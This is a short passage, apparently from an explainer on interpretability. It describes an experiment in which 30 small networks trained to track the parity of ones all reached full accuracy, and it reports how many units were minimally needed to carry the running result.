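Statements of this kind can also reveal differences between networks that give the same answers. He and colleagues trained 30 small networks to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones, and all 30 were 100% accurate. The smallest group of units that reliably carried the running result had two members in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Those numbers show how many units are enough, but not what calculation the units perform.
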